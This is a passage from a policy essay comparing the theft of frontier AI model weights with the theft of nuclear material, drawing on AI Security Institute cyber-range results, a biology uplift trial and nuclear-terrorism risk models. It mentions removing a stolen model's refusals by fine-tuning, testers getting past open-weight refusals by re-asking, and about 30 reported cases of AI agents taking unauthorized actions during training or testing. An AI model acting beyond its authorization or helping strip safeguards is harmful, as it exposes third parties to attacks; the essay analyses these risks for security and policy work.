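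A criminal gang that wants to break into computer networks may face no delay, since the model may never refuse to help. If it does refuse, an engineer who can get a frontier model running on dozens of rented chips can probably also learn to fine-tune it to comply. This would take some extra computing power and perhaps a week or two of work, including several failed attempts.

A terrorist cell seeking a biological weapon would find refusals harder to remove without such an engineer. A cell running the model slowly on an ordinary server would also have to rent AI chips to modify it. Filtering could delay the cell for much longer, because choosing the right material takes some of the expertise it hoped to get from the model. Even so, removing refusals is a far smaller task than the year or so of work that a group starting with stolen uranium might need.

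If the stolen weights leak, the least skilled users no longer have to remove the safeguards themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open-weight models with the refusals removed. One capable person could do the same for a leaked frontier model, and everyone else could download the result.

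## From a running model to real harm

Once a stolen model is running and no longer refuses requests, the thief still has to cause harm with it. Someone with a finished bomb only has to deliver and detonate it, whereas someone with stolen fissile material may have a year of work left. A running model can be like the finished bomb or like the material, depending on what the thief wants to do. It can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, but it cannot do the laboratory work for a biological weapon. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals might have to use the model for months before gaining much.

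### Breaking into computer networks

A cyberattack needs no workshop, rare material or manual skill, so the model can carry out most of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much of an attack they can complete alone. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

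In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved Cooling Tower, a test involving industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed. A stolen copy's abilities could therefore depend on which version the thief took, even if both versions had the same name.

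Both simulated networks were small and poorly protected. The models began with access to the network, nobody was looking for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then built harder tests. In December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

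| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

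In Zero Energy, AISI told the models to take control of the research part of a company's network, but gave them no login details and left them to find a method. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A thief would probably pay more. Renting the 32 chips that Hyperstack used for Kimi K3 would cost just under $1,000 for 15.4 hours, if the thief used them only for this run. A larger model would need more chips, but the cost would still be small for a criminal gang.

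Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no real users or cloud services, which most real organisations have.

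Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI on the obstacles a real attacker would still face: the model's safeguards, the developer's monitoring, getting into the victim's network, and avoiding or outpacing any security team. Someone with a stolen copy escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the safeguards. AISI disabled the safeguards for its test, so in that respect the test was closer to a thief's situation than to an ordinary customer's.

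The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on computer security. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

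A criminal may need only some attacks to succeed. A gang that wants money can try many companies and profit if only a few have weak security. If each attack took $1,000 of computing and one in fifty succeeded, each success would cost $50,000 in computing on average, which a ransom from a large company could easily cover. A gang with stolen uranium would probably have enough for only one or two bombs, so it would have little chance to try again after a failure.

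Tests on real products also suggest that the models have limits. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent of the challenges in each of the lower three categories and none in the top one.

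AI agents also reached real systems in 2026, sometimes without anyone intending it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorized actions during training or testing, about half of which affected an outside party. Deliberate attacks seem to be increasing too. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a major AI-fuelled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and says the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Victims looking harder for signs of AI may explain some of that rise, and none of it is evidence of stolen weights. But it does suggest that criminals can already use AI without stealing a frontier model.

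Attackers may still have work to do after a break-in. A gang seeking a ransom, for example, must lock or copy the victim's data, negotiate, and collect the money without getting caught. A model could help with much of this, and criminals have done it for years without AI.

In cyberattacks, then, a running model is like a finished bomb because the thief has little work left, but a single use does much less damage. Victims of most break-ins lose money and time, and they can often restore their systems from backups. An attack on a hospital or a power network could kill people, but probably far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands that the National Academies estimated for a nuclear explosion in a major city. However, the thief can use the model again the next day or attack many networks at once.

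These results are also the best evidence against the AI Frontiers claim that AI is "not a weapon at all". The word "weapon" fits fairly well when a thief can give the model a target and leave it to work out the attack. It is a poor description of the model in general, because a company can use the same model to find and fix its own weaknesses.

### Making a biological weapon

A model can explain published research, suggest a plan and help someone find out why an experiment failed. But that person must still obtain materials, work safely in a laboratory, produce a weapon and find a way to use it. The model's value to a thief depends on how much its advice improves the chance of completing that work.

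The best public evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resembled virus production. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

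Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work. It is also weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high.

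The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

The intermediate results favour AI a little more. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group typically succeeded about six days sooner. Combining the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so they could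 not rule out that AI made success slightly less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than the comparison they had planned.

The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the hardest tasks, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone. James Frank made a similar point about bomb blueprints. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

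In some ways a terrorist cell would have a harder time than the trial's participants, who did not have to hide from the police. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to carry out a whole project. But a cell could work for longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and use a better model. The trial used models that were new in mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 could do.

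A trained biologist might also get much more from a model than a novice would. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Aum Shinrikyo had scientifically trained members, and a similar group with a stolen model would be more worrying than the trial's undergraduates, though it would also need the model less. Nobody can tell from a trial of novices whether a model would turn such a group's probable failure into success.

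Developers have been more worried than the trial's main result might suggest. While the trial was under way, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Bengio and colleagues noted that several developers acted because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Those decisions do not conflict with the trial, because its results are consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement. A company can reasonably act on that possibility before anyone has confirmed it. But the trial's best estimate, a modest benefit, is more useful than the worst case for estimating how much a typical thief would gain.

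A would-be bioterrorist with a running model is therefore in roughly the position of someone with a stolen bomb design, who has knowledge but must still find materials and do the physical work. The bioterrorist is somewhat better off, because a model can answer questions as problems arise and a biological weapon does not require anything like an enrichment plant. But the model supplies no physical ingredient, whereas a thief with stolen uranium already has the hardest ingredient to get. So the bioterrorist quite possibly has as much difficult work left as the uranium thief.

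The AI Frontiers claim is strongest here. A model that helps with biology is not a weapon, and its advice is dangerous only if someone can act on it. Stealing one could still be very harmful, because many groups can use copies of the same file. If the weights leaked and a hundred groups tried to build a weapon, even a small improvement in each group's chances would matter.

### What a rival government would gain

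A government that stole a frontier model might use it to break into foreign networks, analyse intelligence or help its scientists design weapons. The AI Frontiers commentary is probably right that most of the value would come gradually, as people used the model for one task after another.

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that speeds up AI research is especially worth stealing. He suggests that stealing any other model may not be worthwhile, since the companies would probably tighten their security afterward. A thief who expected only one chance would therefore have a reason to wait for such a model, although Banerjee would not be surprised if thieves got many chances.

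A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the speed-up. Suppose a model makes its owner's research *m* times as fast, while a rival without it continues at the ordinary pace. After *t* months, the owner's lead has grown by

t × (m − 1) months of ordinary progress

Banerjee's hypothetical model makes research five times as fast, so in six months it would add 24 months to the lead over a rival. If the rival stole the model but had fewer chips, its research might become only three times as fast. The lead would then grow by 12 months instead of 24, so the theft would save the rival a year of ordinary progress. If the model made research only 1.2 times as fast, six months would add little more than one month to the lead. Stealing it would save the rival at most that much time, apart from any immediate gains from using a better model.

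The factor of five is an illustration, and a developer's own estimate of the real figure might be too high. A company could measure how much of its research a model does, but that differs from how much faster the research goes. If the model wrote nearly all the code but researchers still waited just as long for chips to run their experiments, the overall speed-up would be small. ITPro reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned in late 2026 that AI was approaching the point where systems could build themselves without human control. If he is right, future models may be more worth stealing than any that exist now.

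A lead also matters for safety policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democratic countries can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones. By this argument, a theft that cut the American lead by several months would equally reduce how long American companies could slow down to be careful.

But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China depends on much more than measured differences between models, and that people often overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress. The political effect of a theft could therefore be larger than its technical effect. News that China had stolen a model might persuade American companies and officials to speed up, even if China lacked the chips to make much use of the model.

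Banerjee thinks a government that stole the weights from the United States would be unlikely to publish them, because revealing the theft would hurt it diplomatically. He says activists who believe in open access to AI might publish them, but he thinks it very unlikely that such a group could steal them.

Stealing a model that sped up AI research would be more like stealing equipment for making better weapons than like stealing fissile material or a bomb, and the model's value would depend on how fully the thief could use it. The AI Frontiers commentary allows for one exception, a future breakthrough that gives the first country to achieve it a lasting advantage. Having the most advanced AI could then become all-or-nothing, as having a nuclear weapon is, and stealing a model just before that point might be worth more than any theft of uranium.

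### What a thief could download instead

Unlike highly enriched uranium, a stolen AI model has legal substitutes, because anyone can download a powerful open-weight model. The extra harm from a theft therefore depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of the best open-weight ones.

The best estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as models released four months earlier, and it got as far on The Last Ones as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. By October 2026, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to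 seven months behind on hacking.

On a broader measure of ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show, because open-weight models fall further behind on private tests. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* says the lag of Chinese models may grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make distillation harder.

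A single test can give a very different impression from a combined index. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot has released, beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test. On the research firm Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, the same model scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. A thief interested in one task would care about the gap on that task rather than the average.

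An open-weight model may already be good enough for attacks on poorly protected companies, and a gang that can use one has little reason to steal a model's weights. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested alongside them.

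A stolen model would be more useful against better-protected targets. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level in hacking during 2027, so someone who stole Astra's weights in December 2026 might have had several months in which few other criminals had anything comparable. That head start would help partly because defenders would have had less time to fix their systems.

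AISI warns that its estimate applies only to hacking. The gap could be larger in biology, where open-weight developers have more reason to filter out dangerous material. A government such as China's, whose own companies make some of the best open-weight models, would gain most from stealing an unreleased model, which would be further ahead than any public comparison shows. AI Frontiers suggests that slightly older open-weight models might be enough for routine military work, such as logistics and maintenance.

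Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model therefore loses value over time. Uranium taken in 1995 could still go into a bomb today, and it would be no easier for anyone else to get. A model stolen in 2025 can still do everything it could then, but in many fields anyone can now download a better one. Guarding a model's weights delays wider access to its capabilities, perhaps by less than a year, and by the end of that delay the company has a more capable model to guard.

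## What defence in depth loses when little stands after the theft

Governments guard their fissile material, but they also pay for border detectors, police work and intelligence, any of which might stop a plot after a theft. A company whose model weights are stolen has much less to fall back on. How much protection it lacks as a result depends on how much those later barriers would have added, which two nuclear analysts have tried to quantify.

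### Twenty weak barriers

A terrorist group that wants to explode a nuclear bomb has to get the material, move it, build the device and set it off. It must succeed at every stage, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Levi (2006), in *Prepared Statement of Michael A. Levi*, showed a US Senate subcommittee how much this could help a weak defence. He imagined twenty independent measures, each with a 10 per cent chance of defeating a plot. A plot would have a 90 per cent chance of getting past any one of them, but its chance of getting past all twenty would be

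0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Together, the measures would therefore stop about 88 per cent of plots, which Levi rounded up to 90. He argued that equipment such as a radiation detector may be worth having even if most plots would get past it. He added that the effect would be stronger if each measure also forced the group to change its plans.

Levi did not say how many of the twenty would come after a theft. Suppose that twelve do. If a thief could cause harm with almost no further work, those twelve would have no chance to act, and the other eight would stop

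1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

or 57 per cent of plots. The share that succeed would rise from 12 to 43 per cent. To stop 88 per cent again, each of the eight measures would need a 23 per cent chance of defeating a plot instead of 10.

After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. In a later talk, which the Wilson Center's *Book Launch* summarises, Levi replied that nuclear terrorists have to be lucky at every stage too. He is right about any single plot, but the IRA's version still applies when there are many, because the defence has to stop all of them. Against ten independent plots, the twenty measures would have a 27 per cent chance of stopping every one, and the eight would have a 0.4 per cent chance. A leak of stolen weights would make this worse, because every group that got a copy would skip all the early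 measures.

Later barriers may also discourage people from attempting the theft. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book on the subject, reports that many terrorist organisations seem cautious in their choice of methods. Their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation they expect to fail. Levi compares uranium smuggling with the cocaine trade. By one American estimate, cocaine leaving South America for the United States had only a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. A drug smuggler can lose that much and still make a profit, but a group with enough uranium for one bomb can't build it if its only shipment is lost.

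A thief with a stolen file is better off than either smuggler, because the thief can send several copies and keep the original. Anyone deciding whether to steal weights can therefore expect to be able to use them, which probably makes the theft more attractive than it would be if most of the difficult work came afterwards.

### Bunn's model

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, gives a fuller calculation. For each attempt by a terrorist group, he multiplies three probabilities:

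chance of an attack = chance of getting the material × chance of building a workable bomb × chance of delivering and detonating it

A group might get the material by attacking a site, using an insider, buying it on the black market or persuading a state to supply it. Bunn multiplies the chance that the group chooses each route by the chance that the route works, then adds the results. In his example they come to 0.20. He gives a group that has the material a 40 per cent chance of making a bomb, and a group with a bomb a 70 per cent chance of using it, so an attempt has a 5.6 per cent chance of ending in an attack:

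0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

He also supposes that two groups want a bomb and that each has a 30 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year. That gives six attempts in ten years, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.29

In the lecture *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, Bunn (2020) set out a pessimistic and an optimistic set of values. The third row below combines his figures for the four ways of getting the material.

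| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want a bomb | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that a group makes an attempt in a year | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt gets the material | 19% | 10% |
| Chance of building a workable bomb | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of an attack within ten years | 27% | 0.8% |

On these figures, a group that had the material would have a 28 per cent chance of exploding a bomb in the pessimistic case (0.4 × 0.7) and an 8 per cent chance in the optimistic one (0.2 × 0.4). Even in the pessimistic case, nearly three-quarters of successful thieves would fail later. If every group with the material succeeded, the ten-year chance of an attack would rise from 27 to 71 per cent in the pessimistic case, and from 0.8 to almost 10 per cent in the optimistic one.

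These numbers are one expert's judgements, and Bunn invites readers to substitute their own. His two cases also differ most in how often groups try, with the pessimist expecting six times as many attempts as the optimist. That difference is not evidence of how hard it is to build a bomb.

### The same calculation for weights

The matching product for model weights has one more term:

chance of harm = chance of getting the weights × chance of getting the model to run × chance of removing any safeguards in the way × chance of causing serious harm with the model

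For a state or a well-funded gang with good engineers, the second and third terms are probably close to 1, so the result depends mostly on the theft and on what the thief wants to do. The last term may be high for a gang attacking poorly protected companies and low for a terrorist cell that wants a biological weapon.

The last term also needs different treatment from its nuclear counterpart. Bunn's model assumes that each successful theft gives one group one chance, which is reasonable if the material is enough for only one or two bombs. But if *n* groups have copies of the same weights and each has a chance *h* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is

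1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With a hundred groups and a 1 per cent chance for each, this comes to 63 per cent. That figure overstates the theft's effect if some groups would have succeeded without the model. It may also be too high because groups might fail for the same reason, such as a mistake the model makes every time. But the formula shows how a leaked model could lead to a disaster even if almost everyone who tried to misuse it failed.

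In either product, halving any term halves the risk. A government worried about nuclear terrorism can therefore spend its money wherever it reduces the risk most, whether on guarding the material, catching smugglers or breaking up groups that want a bomb. If most of the later terms for weights are close to 1 and hard to reduce, the owner has to concentrate on preventing the theft. Each further improvement there will probably cost more than the last, because a sensible company will already have made the cheap ones.

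Preventing a theft is also worth more when few obstacles remain after it. Bunn put the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion, including some of its effects on the world economy. He put the chance that a successful thief goes on to explode a bomb at 28 per cent, which gives each theft an expected cost of $1.12 trillion. If every theft led to an attack, the expected cost would be $4 trillion.

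### How much harder the theft must be

Suppose a store of fissile material and a set of model weights each have a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. Suppose also that 20 per cent of nuclear thefts and 90 per cent of weight thefts lead to equally severe harm. These figures are invented, although 20 per cent lies between Bunn's optimistic and pessimistic values.

- Fissile material: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or one chance in 500 each year
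- Model weights: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, or about one chance in 111 each year

To bring the risk from the weights down to one in 500, their owner would have to cut the yearly chance of theft from 1 per cent to about 0.22 per cent, which is 4.5 times lower than the chance for the fissile material. That factor is 90 divided by 20, so it would be the same if the chance of theft were one in a thousand or one in ten.

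| Nuclear thefts that lead to harm | Weight thefts that lead to harm | Odds of theft needed for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 4.5 times lower |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 times lower |
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 times lower |
| 60% | 30% | 2 times higher |

The top row is the view that stolen weights are close to a finished weapon while stolen uranium is not. Someone who combined Nevo's account of what a weight thief still has to do with Bunn's figures for bombs would reach something like it. Hinton's comparison fits the 60 and 90 per cent row, because he thinks the obstacle in both cases is getting hold of the weights or the material. The 20 and 30 per cent row suits people who think both thieves still have a lot to do, such as those persuaded by Ord's argument about running costs or by AI Frontiers' doubts. In the bottom row, a capable group could probably build a bomb but a stolen model would seldom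 lead to disaster, so the fissile material would need better protection than the weights.

Two of the rows have a factor of 1.5, but the risks in one are three times those in the other. In the row with 60 and 90 per cent, the yearly risks are 0.6 per cent for fissile material and 0.9 per cent for weights. In the row with 20 and 30 per cent, they are 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. The factor can be used to decide how well a company should guard weights compared with uranium, but not whether either is safe enough.

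The assumption of equal harm matters at least as much as the percentages. If weight thefts lead to harm 4.5 times as often as thefts of fissile material, and the harm from a bomb costs Bunn's $4 trillion, the expected damage from the two thefts is equal when the harm from stolen weights costs about $890 billion. A series of ransom attacks would probably cost far less than that, while a pandemic could cost much more. A thief with a stolen model is most likely to succeed at less destructive attacks, so the expected damage from the two thefts differs less than the top row suggests.

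Thieves' calculations lead to an adjustment in the opposite direction, because Bunn expects groups to make more attempts when they think success is likely. If twice as many people tried to steal weights because they could use them easily, equally guarded weights would be twice as likely to be stolen. In the top row, the owner would then have to cut each attempt's chance of success to a ninth.

### Time, traces and something to recover

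A product of probabilities leaves out how long each step takes. Suppose that once the authorities know about a theft, they have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding the thieves. A group that needs a year to build a bomb would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. A group that had already recruited its team and made most of the parts might need two months, which would cut that chance to 19 per cent. The IAEA's conversion times for a state with everything ready are days or weeks, so such a state would face almost no delay. A capable thief could probably be using stolen model weights within weeks as well.

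To make good use of the delay, Levi suggested that governments keep radiation detectors in storage and deploy them when they learned of a theft. Most of the cost of detectors is the labour to operate them, so storing them would be relatively cheap. People would also accept more hazardous methods of inspecting cargo in an emergency. He wanted agreements under which nuclear sites would report any theft promptly, and thought these warnings might be the most useful intelligence the searchers could get.

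None of this works unless somebody notices the theft. Mueller thinks that the owner of a stolen bomb or batch of uranium would soon miss it, and that a worldwide pursuit would follow the loss of a bomb. But Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, found that in virtually all known thefts of weapons-usable material, nobody had noticed the loss until the authorities seized the material. Mueller is probably right about finished weapons, which are easy to count. Bulk material is harder to track, and Potter noted that some countries had never physically inventoried theirs. However, most of the known thefts were much too small for a bomb, and the loss of a larger amount would be easier to spot.

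An AI company can't detect the copying of a file by counting what it has, so it must find signs of the copying in its computer records, learn of it from an informer or see the model appear somewhere else. If it notices nothing, the thief has as much time as they want. An unnoticed theft of uranium gives the thief the same advantage, but building a bomb still involves many steps that could attract attention.

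A bomb-maker needs recruits, equipment and a route to the target, and each gives investigators something to look for. Levi proposed that intelligence officers pose as nuclear scientists to find out how terrorist groups recruit experts. According to Potter, Levi also favoured sting operations against people trying to buy material, because a group that feared a trap might give up. A thief who rents chips to run a stolen model leaves behind a customer account and payment records, but one who already owns the computers may not need to approach anybody.

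After an attack, investigators can also compare the bomb's radioactive debris with samples from known nuclear facilities to trace where its material came from. Levi thought this was the best hope against hostile governments, which are better than terrorists at evading border checks but have more to fear from retaliation. In 2006 he considered the collection of reference samples the weakest part of the system. Mueller thinks the risk of being traced makes it very unlikely that any state would give terrorists a bomb.

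Tracing a stolen model would be harder. The victim of a cyberattack might not be able to tell whether the attacker had used a model, let alone which one. Even if investigators identified the model, this would lead them only to the company that built it. They would need other evidence to identify the government that stole the weights and passed them on.

Finally, the authorities can take uranium back, and if they recover all of it, the group must steal more. Seizing a computer that holds stolen weights would achieve less, because other copies might survive.

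### Smuggled uranium is hard to find

Stolen fissile material is hard to recover. Enough for a bomb would fit in a suitcase, and Bunn writes that finding it becomes a thousand times harder once it leaves its proper site.

Levi accepted that highly enriched uranium is hard to detect but thought that critics worried too much about the worst case. He argued that terrorists would have to take whatever material they could get, and that much of it gives off more radiation than pure weapons-grade uranium. This is a fair reply for plutonium but less reassuring for uranium, which is the better material for a group that wants to build the simpler kind of bomb. Levi called it unrealistic to monitor every mile of the American border for radiation, and expected ordinary efforts to catch terrorists to provide most of the protection there.

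Bunn and Levi both conclude that preventing the theft is the most effective defence. Bunn wants several layers but says that the first offers by far the best opportunity to reduce the risk. Levi, who did more than most to argue for the later layers, told the Senate that detecting smuggled weapons would never be as powerful as securing them at the source. Stolen uranium is hard to find, so it differs less from stolen weights than the physical contrast between a metal and a file suggests. Building the bomb is a separate barrier that remains even if the search fails completely.

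### When the layers fail together

Levi calculates as if the twenty measures were independent, but a capable group has better odds against all of them, as with Mueller's obstacles. Bunn warned his students that "in security, failures are not independent". Unlike earthquakes, terrorists look for the weakest site, study its defences and try to bring enough people and equipment to defeat them.

Many layers of defence can stop far fewer plots when some groups are much more capable than others. Levi complained that planners thought only about a "Ten-Foot Tall Terrorist" who could evade almost any defence, when many real groups were only five feet tall. Suppose that half of all plots come from each kind of group, and that each measure has a 19 per cent chance of stopping a weaker group and a 1 per cent chance of stopping a stronger one. Twenty measures would then stop more than 98 per cent of the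 weaker groups' plots but only 18 per cent of the stronger groups', or 58 per cent overall. In Levi's version, where each measure has the same average chance of success, 10 per cent, but it applies to every group, they would stop 88 per cent.

Removing the twelve measures after the theft would now reduce the total from 58 to 45 per cent, a much smaller drop than from 88 to 57. The first eight measures would already have stopped most of the weaker groups, and five out of six successful thieves would be highly capable. The later measures would therefore stop only a quarter of the groups that reached them, instead of nearly three-quarters. If the people who can steal well-guarded uranium are mostly people who can also build a bomb, the nuclear system gets less protection from its later barriers than it seems to, and the owners of weights are at less of a disadvantage for having few such barriers.

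However, according to the Wilson Center's account of his talk, Levi criticised the habit of assuming that a group that got the material could also master the engineering. Barriers that require different skills, such as bribery and metalwork, are closer to independent, so the later ones should still stop some of the thieves who got past the earlier ones.

This reply works less well for weights. Someone who can break into a leading AI company probably knows a lot about computers, or works with people who do, and can use much of the same knowledge to run the model, remove its refusals and attack other networks with it. Making a biological weapon is an exception, because hacking skill doesn't help in a laboratory. Theft by an insider who was trusted with the files but has no money or chips is another exception.

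### How far to trust the numbers

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion, attributed to Mueller, to more than one in two, attributed to Graham Allison.

The real disagreement is a little smaller than that. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, explains that his forecast of "more likely than not" was for the ten years after 2004, which works out at about one chance in 15 each year. The lower figure is what Mueller's chain of twenty obstacles gives if a group has a one-in-three chance of overcoming each:

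(1/3)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.5 billion

This calculation gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The yearly risk would also depend on how many groups tried. Levi's calculation has the same form, but he gives the plotters a 90 per cent chance at each of twenty steps, which gives them a 12 per cent chance overall. With an even chance at each step, the answer would be about one in a million. Nobody has good evidence for any of these values, and small changes in them greatly change the result when all twenty are multiplied together.

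Asking more experts does not settle how likely a nuclear attack is. Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey produced an average estimate of 29.2 per cent for an attack within ten years, almost exactly the result of Bunn's first example, though Bunn calls this a coincidence. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) adds that 62 per cent of the experts gave answers between 10 and 50 per cent, and that the top of that range would justify five times as much spending on defence as the bottom.

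Events do not settle the question quickly either. Allison bet on an attack by the end of 2014 and lost. He then made the same forecast for the ten years to the end of 2024, which also passed without one. He rightly argues that a single failure is weak evidence against odds of 51 per cent, since even two failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. But a forecast that only many decades without an attack could refute is little use to anyone setting a security budget now.

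Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can meaningfully quantify the risk of nuclear terrorism. They also object that models like Bunn's treat terrorists like machine parts with fixed failure rates. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations instead. If an expert must estimate in advance how likely a group is to choose each route, much of what the model was meant to calculate has already been assumed.

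The comparison between weights and uranium avoids part of this problem, because the yearly chance of theft cancels out. It still needs an estimate of how often a nuclear thief would succeed, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose that twelve of Mueller's twenty obstacles came after the theft and a group had an even chance of overcoming each. Only one nuclear theft in about 4,000 would then lead to an explosion. If stolen weights led to harm 90 per cent of the time, their chance of theft would have to be nearly 3,700 times lower than the uranium's for the risks to be equal. No company could meet that standard, but none would need to. If bombs are so hard to build that stolen uranium is almost harmless, a company could accept more risk than the uranium's owner does and still be safe enough.

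Downes and Hobbs think that models of this kind are still useful for finding exactly where people disagree, so that researchers can study those points. For weights, researchers can study some of the terms directly. They can time how long it takes to get an unfamiliar AI model running, try to remove its safeguards and measure what it can do in a simulated network. Nobody can responsibly give a group of amateurs highly enriched uranium to test how far they get in building a bomb.

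## Barriers that could be placed after the theft of weights

A thief who steals a complete nuclear warhead doesn't have to build a bomb, so the United States built obstacles to unauthorized use into its warheads. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed similar obstacles for AI models. Some would make stolen weights hard to run, while others would limit what a thief could do with them.

### Locks inside a warhead

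After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported that hundreds of American nuclear weapons in allied countries had only token American guards. Kennedy ordered technical controls on the 7,000 weapons then assigned to NATO commands, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by the computer scientist Ross Anderson. The best-known control is the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code.

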